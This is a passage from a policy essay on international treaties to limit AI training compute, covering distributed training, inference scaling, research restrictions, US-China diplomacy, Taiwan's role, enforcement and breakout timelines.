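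Some proposed thresholds already look dated. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Belfield's 2024 threshold for extra scrutiny would therefore not have covered most of a leading company's new models, although that year's releases included small, cheap models as well as the most capable ones.

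### Training spread over many sites

Developers have usually trained large models in one or a few data centres because the chips must exchange data constantly. Newer methods need much less communication between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of multi-site training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips in several distant places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community supplies the chips and no central body runs the project.

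Both versions weaken the link between a large training run and a large building. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s. If 20 data centres with 5,000 each could do it together, inspectors would have to monitor much smaller sites, each using about 5 megawatts. Satellite detection hasn't been shown to work on sites that small.

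Decentralised training is also a problem because no single owner can switch it off. Ansari reports a sceptical view that governing AI chips would require total control over distributed computing, and that such control is unrealistic. Ansari also warns that the physical signs of large training runs could fade within a decade.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, tested the MIRI draft in a computer model and found that developers could exceed its training limit by spreading training across sites that are each small enough to stay undeclared. Rahman works at MIRI, which published the draft. The cost would rise steeply with the size of the training run, from an amount a small company could afford at 10^24 FLOP to billions of dollars at 10^26. Developers have little reason to pay the extra cost today, but they might under a treaty.

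The model extrapolates far beyond real experiments. The largest published run that used these methods took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI limit, and produced a model with 73 billion parameters. The general finding is more reliable than the cost estimates for the largest models.

Rahman proposes adding a memory limit to the definition of a cluster. This would also help regulate memory-rich chips like Nvidia's H20, but it would bring more ordinary computers under the treaty. He particularly emphasises tracking chips, because spreading a training run over many sites wastes computing power and so requires more chips. The more of the world's chips a registry covers, the harder it is to collect enough unregistered ones. Whistleblower programmes and inspections would raise the risk of getting caught, especially during a long run.

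### When models improve after training

Limits on training also do not cover abilities that a model gains after training. A reasoning model works through a problem in many steps before answering, and it can often do better with more computing power for those steps. The steps are part of inference, so a limit on training does not apply to them.

OpenAI's models show how large the gains after pretraining can be. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests, according to IT之家. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four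 measures of ability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

The MIRI draft covers some of this by limiting further training of existing models, which would restrict reinforcement learning. But owners could still run those models on as many monitored chips as they liked and let them reason for longer.

Running a model (inference) takes far fewer chips than training it, so if a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed and someone had a copy, a small undeclared cluster might be enough to use it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control inference as well, with more intrusive checks. They therefore want a halt before anyone trains such a model.

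### Lower limits, production controls and research restrictions

Governments could lower the limits as methods improve, but this would burden a growing number of owners who pose little danger. If the limit fell to one H100-equivalent, someone with four RTX 4090 gaming cards in one computer would have to declare them. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. A lower limit would not make small sites easier to find, but it would give authorities legal grounds to act when a witness led them to one.

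If treaty controls sent every new chip straight to a monitored data centre, owners of hidden data centres could not add to their stock, and inspectors would only have to search for chips made before the treaty. This would require constant supervision of chipmakers and cause delays for their customers.

The chips already hidden would wear out slowly. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, according to Rahman. That is about one failure per chip every six years of continuous use, and owners can repair some faults. If better methods tripled each chip's usefulness every year, a surviving chip would be several hundred times as useful after six years. Production controls would therefore cause delay mainly if methods stopped improving so quickly.

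This is why the MIRI draft would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that hardware limits would no longer constrain it.

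Governments would check compliance with the research restrictions by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Inspectors at monitored data centres could require developers to use only training methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits effective. Scientists would lose some freedom to work and publish, governments would gain a reason to watch them, and the public might miss useful discoveries. The draft's exemptions for specialised uses would reduce that loss.

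It is unclear how much time this would add. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumed that restrictions would slow the improvement in methods from threefold a year to 50% a year. The 16-H100 limit would then last almost seven years instead of 2.5, still well short of the decades a halt might need. Nobody has tested the assumption, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work.

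Slower progress would also make long secret projects more worthwhile. Rahman calculates that a training run lasting more than about four and a half months will at present be overtaken by a later one with better chips, better methods and more money. Under the restrictions, that period would grow to about two years, though a longer project would also give witnesses and inspectors more time to expose it.

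The draft's checks on research rely on few people being able to do it. Scher and colleagues put the number at thousands or tens of thousands. That is less reassuring now that AI systems can do some of the work. OpenAI reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Since the draft would let owners keep running existing models, inspectors would also have to make sure nobody used them for forbidden research.

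## Would states accept and enforce such a treaty?

Neither the United States nor China seems close to accepting a treaty that limits AI chips. In autumn 2026 they agreed to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but President Trump refused to slow American development, and his negotiators kept chips out of the talks. Smaller steps, such as exchanging lists of large data centres, are more likely. Enforcement would be hardest if either country broke the treaty.

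### What the main states would gain and lose

The United States has the most to give up. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would end its technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Trump put that lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that believes this will probably see a common limit as a concession to China. It might think differently if the lead were shorter (the MIRI drafters put it at about six months in 2025), or if it feared AI itself more than Chinese AI.

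American companies could also resist. Belfield recalls that drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors. AI developers would have a similar complaint about the MIRI draft, which requires them to show the agency all their training code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP.

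China wants more computing power, and a treaty could restore its access to rented data centres abroad, which the American rule of November 2026 threatens. The Institute for Progress had forecast that these data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The MIRI draft would also give China a veto over what American companies may train.

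China would be accepting limits while it is behind in AI chips. Epoch AI traced less than 6% of the world's frontier AI chips to China. A treaty that froze stocks at that level would make the gap permanent. Many in China also think their position will improve with time. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus there that further American controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

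According to Belfield, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan cooperate with American controls because they worry about China's capabilities and value their alliance with the United States. Those are good reasons to restrict sales to China, but weaker reasons to accept a cap on world production, which would reduce TSMC's, ASML's and SK Hynix's sales everywhere. In return, a treaty would give these companies steadier rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds that Washington's frequent policy changes have made planning difficult for suppliers in these countries.

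The chip-making states could also demand a say, since each supplies something the others cannot quickly replace. The MIRI drafters expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the two founding members on the Executive Council. Because the council decides by consensus, each new member would gain a veto like the one Russia has used in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Countries that only import chips would lose little from a ban on very large training runs, because few of them have companies that could afford one. Their main concern is dependence, and Chatham House advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or operate large groups of AI chips, which would give importers a strong reason to join. They could also turn to China, which formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026,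 but China makes too few chips to replace American supplies.

### Taiwan

A chip treaty needs Taiwan because the chipmaker TSMC is based there, but China would object to Taiwan joining as a state. The MIRI draft bases its solution on Taiwan's nuclear inspections. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and lost China's seat at the United Nations the next year. Beijing regards the ratification as void, but Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could make a similar declaration about chips and accept both routine and challenge inspections.

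The nuclear arrangement has survived a serious test. Taiwan worked secretly towards a nuclear weapon until 1988, when a senior scientist who had been informing the CIA defected. The United States then made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. American pressure contributed more to this outcome than inspections did, and it worked because Taiwan depended on the United States for security and nuclear fuel.

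The rest of the world depends on Taiwan for chips. China would also have far more power over the arrangement than it has over nuclear inspections. The MIRI draft would give China a veto in the treaty's council, which it could use to stop ASML from selling machines to TSMC or to block any increase in a cap on production. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for TSMC helps deter a Chinese attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield", and they would be reluctant to give Beijing such influence over the company.

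The arrangement would also have to count Taiwan as a member for trade. Otherwise the draft's rules would create a presumption against ASML supplying TSMC.

China might ask for concessions on Taiwan's status in return for its cooperation. At the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November, Xi told the United States to do the right thing on Taiwan, and Trump said his country does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026).

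### Where diplomacy stands

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Xi then visited Washington. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks by November.

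Xi called for AI to stay under human control and for the two countries to learn from each other instead of guarding against each other, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). But Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the negotiations, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

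On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the United States released its rule on remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry said the rule went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

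The meeting went ahead anyway. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, and Xi called for more cooperation on AI safety, but the official Chinese account does not mention chips. China had reason to avoid a dispute because its trade truce with the United States was due to expire in January. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks that Beijing's priority is to stop further export controls and that it sees Trump as its best hope of doing so.

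After Trump and Xi met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

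Trump's view of AI rules in general is unclear. He said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In the same week, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. As of 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round of the AI dialogue had taken place.

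The United States has also been building a coalition without China. In December 2025, it and eight other countries, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, announced the Pax Silica declaration on securing the supply chain for AI and semiconductors. Ten more signed in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Pax Silica Declaration*. The declaration is a political commitment and creates no treaty obligations. The coalition could be a starting point for Belfield's agreement because it includes several of the producers that the agreement would need, but Taiwan was not among the first nine members.

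In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Both presidents have so far resisted calls from the technology sector to slow down.

None of these documents or understandings requires a government to declare its chips, limit them or let anyone inspect them. Only the American rule created new obligations concerning hardware, and it binds companies under US law.

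### Could the United States trade chips for restraint?

In the most obvious bargain, the United States would let China buy or rent better chips, and China would accept inspections and limits on their use. China clearly values access to such chips. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. Under this bargain, inspectors would also know from the start where the chips were.

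Chatham House doubts that chips give the United States so much leverage, because smuggling has weakened the controls and better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. It cites DeepSeek, which released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. The point about algorithms is right, but developers with more chips benefit from them too. Chinese companies probably would not have planned to rent so much computing power abroad if they could do without it. Chatham House still wants limits on computing power, combined with checks on who uses cloud services and finished models.

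A more serious problem is that the United States has already been trading chips for other things. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. The United States also lets Chinese companies apply to buy H200s without asking for any limit on training in return. Accepting inspections to get H200s would therefore be a large concession for China. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because China is building its own chips. To get real restraint, the United States would probably have to offer something better, such as Blackwell chips or an end to the restrictions on renting, and Greer's remarks suggest it will not.

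The controls made this bargain possible, since without them the United States would have no access to offer. But they have also made it harder to strike, by giving China a reason to make its own chips and to doubt that any American promise will last. Shares in the Chinese foundry SMIC rose by as much as 9% the day after the November rule, because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. As Chinese production grows, access to American chips will be worth less in a negotiation.

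A first exchange could be small. For example, the United States might license a Chinese company to rent chips in a Malaysian data centre that American and Chinese inspectors could visit. Either side could stop if the other broke its word, and both would learn whether the inspections work.

### Two classes of countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later. India refused to join the treaty because it considered it discriminatory.

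The same complaint against Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would be partly justified, since the United States and its allies would train ever larger models together while other countries applied for certificates to buy chips.

The MIRI draft is fairer in one way, because its limit on training also applies to the United States and China. But if those two governments limited chip production to replacements and modest growth, countries with few chips would have little chance of catching up.

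Supporters can reply that the present system is no fairer. Malaysia and Brazil already need American licences under rules they had no part in writing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has 191 members despite the grievances. Still, four countries have built nuclear weapons outside it, and a treaty meant to stop superintelligence everywhere would fail with four such exceptions.

The Montreal Protocol suggests a better answer. It gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to help those countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A chip treaty could similarly guarantee each importing country a minimum supply of chips or subsidise its use of monitored data centres. Belfield's proposed agency would have to promote access to AI as well as check compliance. The obvious candidates to pay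 for this are the United States, China and the companies that earn the most from AI.

### Would monitoring strengthen authoritarian governments?

Under the MIRI draft, governments would register chips, supervise training and keep track of people able to do forbidden research. An authoritarian government could use the same information to watch scientists it distrusts. It could also cut off a university's computing more easily once the chips were in a large monitored facility. Yet the treaty would do little to stop the government from using AI against its own citizens, because training a face-recognition system takes far less computation than the draft allows.

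Scher and colleagues reply that the danger would be greater without a treaty, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and between one and ten people might control it. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and control shared among several countries.

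The comparison is convincing only if someone could build superintelligence soon and keep it under control. The MIRI drafters doubt that anyone could control it, so their main argument for a treaty is human survival. A reader who thinks superintelligence is far away has more reason to worry about the new powers.

The strength of the objection also depends on what governments monitor. Interviewing researchers and checking what they work on is much more intrusive than counting chips in large data centres, which reveals little about ordinary people. A treaty without research restrictions would be easier to defend against this objection, but its limits on chips would lose their effect sooner.

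### From withheld chips to force

The mildest penalty, and the main one in Belfield's plan, is to stop selling a country new chips. This works slowly, and poorly against a country that makes its own. The MIRI draft adds diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. It would also let the Executive Council remotely disable chips that inspectors could not check, though no reliable method of remote shutdown exists yet.

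If these measures failed, members could disrupt the violator's project, and the draft permits force as a last resort. It also includes a dispute procedure to reduce the chance that a country acts on a mistaken suspicion. Gathering chips into known facilities would make them easier to disable. Scher and colleagues think members could usually disable them without much harm to people nearby.

Past attacks on nuclear sites give reasons for caution about enforcing a treaty by force. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council condemned the strike, and Iraq pursued a larger secret programme. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. An attack on a data centre might likewise delay a project but end inspectors' access. It would also come too late if the owner had already trained the model and stored copies elsewhere.

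Using force against a country outside the treaty would also raise a legal problem. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a country that never joined the treaty has not agreed to any other grounds. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and training an AI model would be hard to present as one.

### When the violator is the United States or China

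None of these penalties would work well against the two leading members, the United States and China. Each could veto the council's decisions about its own conduct and also has a veto in the Security Council. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could in theory cut off American companies, but they rely on the United States for their defence. China would be easier to deprive of foreign equipment, but it would respond by restricting critical minerals.

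The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles in 1987, is a typical example of how such treaties are enforced. The United States accused Russia of breaking it in 2014, and Russia denied the charge. The two countries argued for five years, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

A chip treaty between major powers would depend on each side's fear that the other would resume training. That fear could keep both sides in compliance if inspectors detected cheating early. But it could also lead one side to withdraw first if it merely suspected the other of cheating, especially if a few weeks' lead seemed decisive.

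### How quickly could a country use the chips it kept?

The MIRI draft uses "breakout" to mean a rush to build superintelligence before others can intervene. A government attempting a breakout might ignore the draft's conditions for withdrawal and expel the inspectors. The table shows how long the government's training runs would take on H100s at half their peak 16-bit speed.

| H100s available | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
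|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23 days | 234 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

With a million H100s, a country could finish a training run using a thousand times the compute the MIRI limit allows in about three weeks, before most economic sanctions had much effect. North Korea, by comparison, tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, almost four years after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

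These figures exclude the time needed to prepare data, test methods and reconnect the machines. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. The treaty could lengthen the delay by limiting the links between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. The country would then have to replace its network equipment before training a model.

Destroying the chips would give other countries much more time to respond to a breakout. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the treaty dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI systems, and they rely on inspectors and determined governments to stop a breakout. That is a reasonable choice against a small country, but it leaves very little time to respond to the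 United States or China, which could already have more than enough chips.

### Smaller agreements

Governments could start with steps that require less trust. The incident channel agreed in September is the easiest, since it reveals nothing about hardware. Greer noted that most governments have no AI department, so each side must first decide who will answer. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge the two governments to start talking regularly before an emergency. Even an established channel can fail. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined an American call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

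Notice of large training runs would be more informative. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, and the agreement later continued with Russia. The United States and China could announce any training run above 10^26 FLOP and its expected length. This would reduce surprises, but companies would dislike revealing their plans. Unlike a missile launch, which is visible from space, a training run can look like any other work in a data centre, so neither government could be sure that the other had announced every run.

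Lists of large data centres would be easier to check. Under the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their declared strategic arms. A first list for AI could cover sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites can probably find if nobody hides them. Each government could check the other's list against its own satellite images, without either admitting foreign inspectors, and ask for an explanation of any large site missing from the list.

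The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, so the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other national intelligence. The superpowers accepted regular on-site inspections only in 1987. AI governance probably does not have fifteen years to spare, because algorithms are improving so quickly. The two governments could save time by allowing a trial inspection of one data centre in each country while they are still exchanging lists.

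China would have a particular reason to leave sites off its list, since some may contain smuggled chips. It would be more likely to declare them if the United States promised not to use the list to prosecute suppliers or tighten export controls. American officials would find that promise hard to defend at home, but without it China might omit its most important sites.
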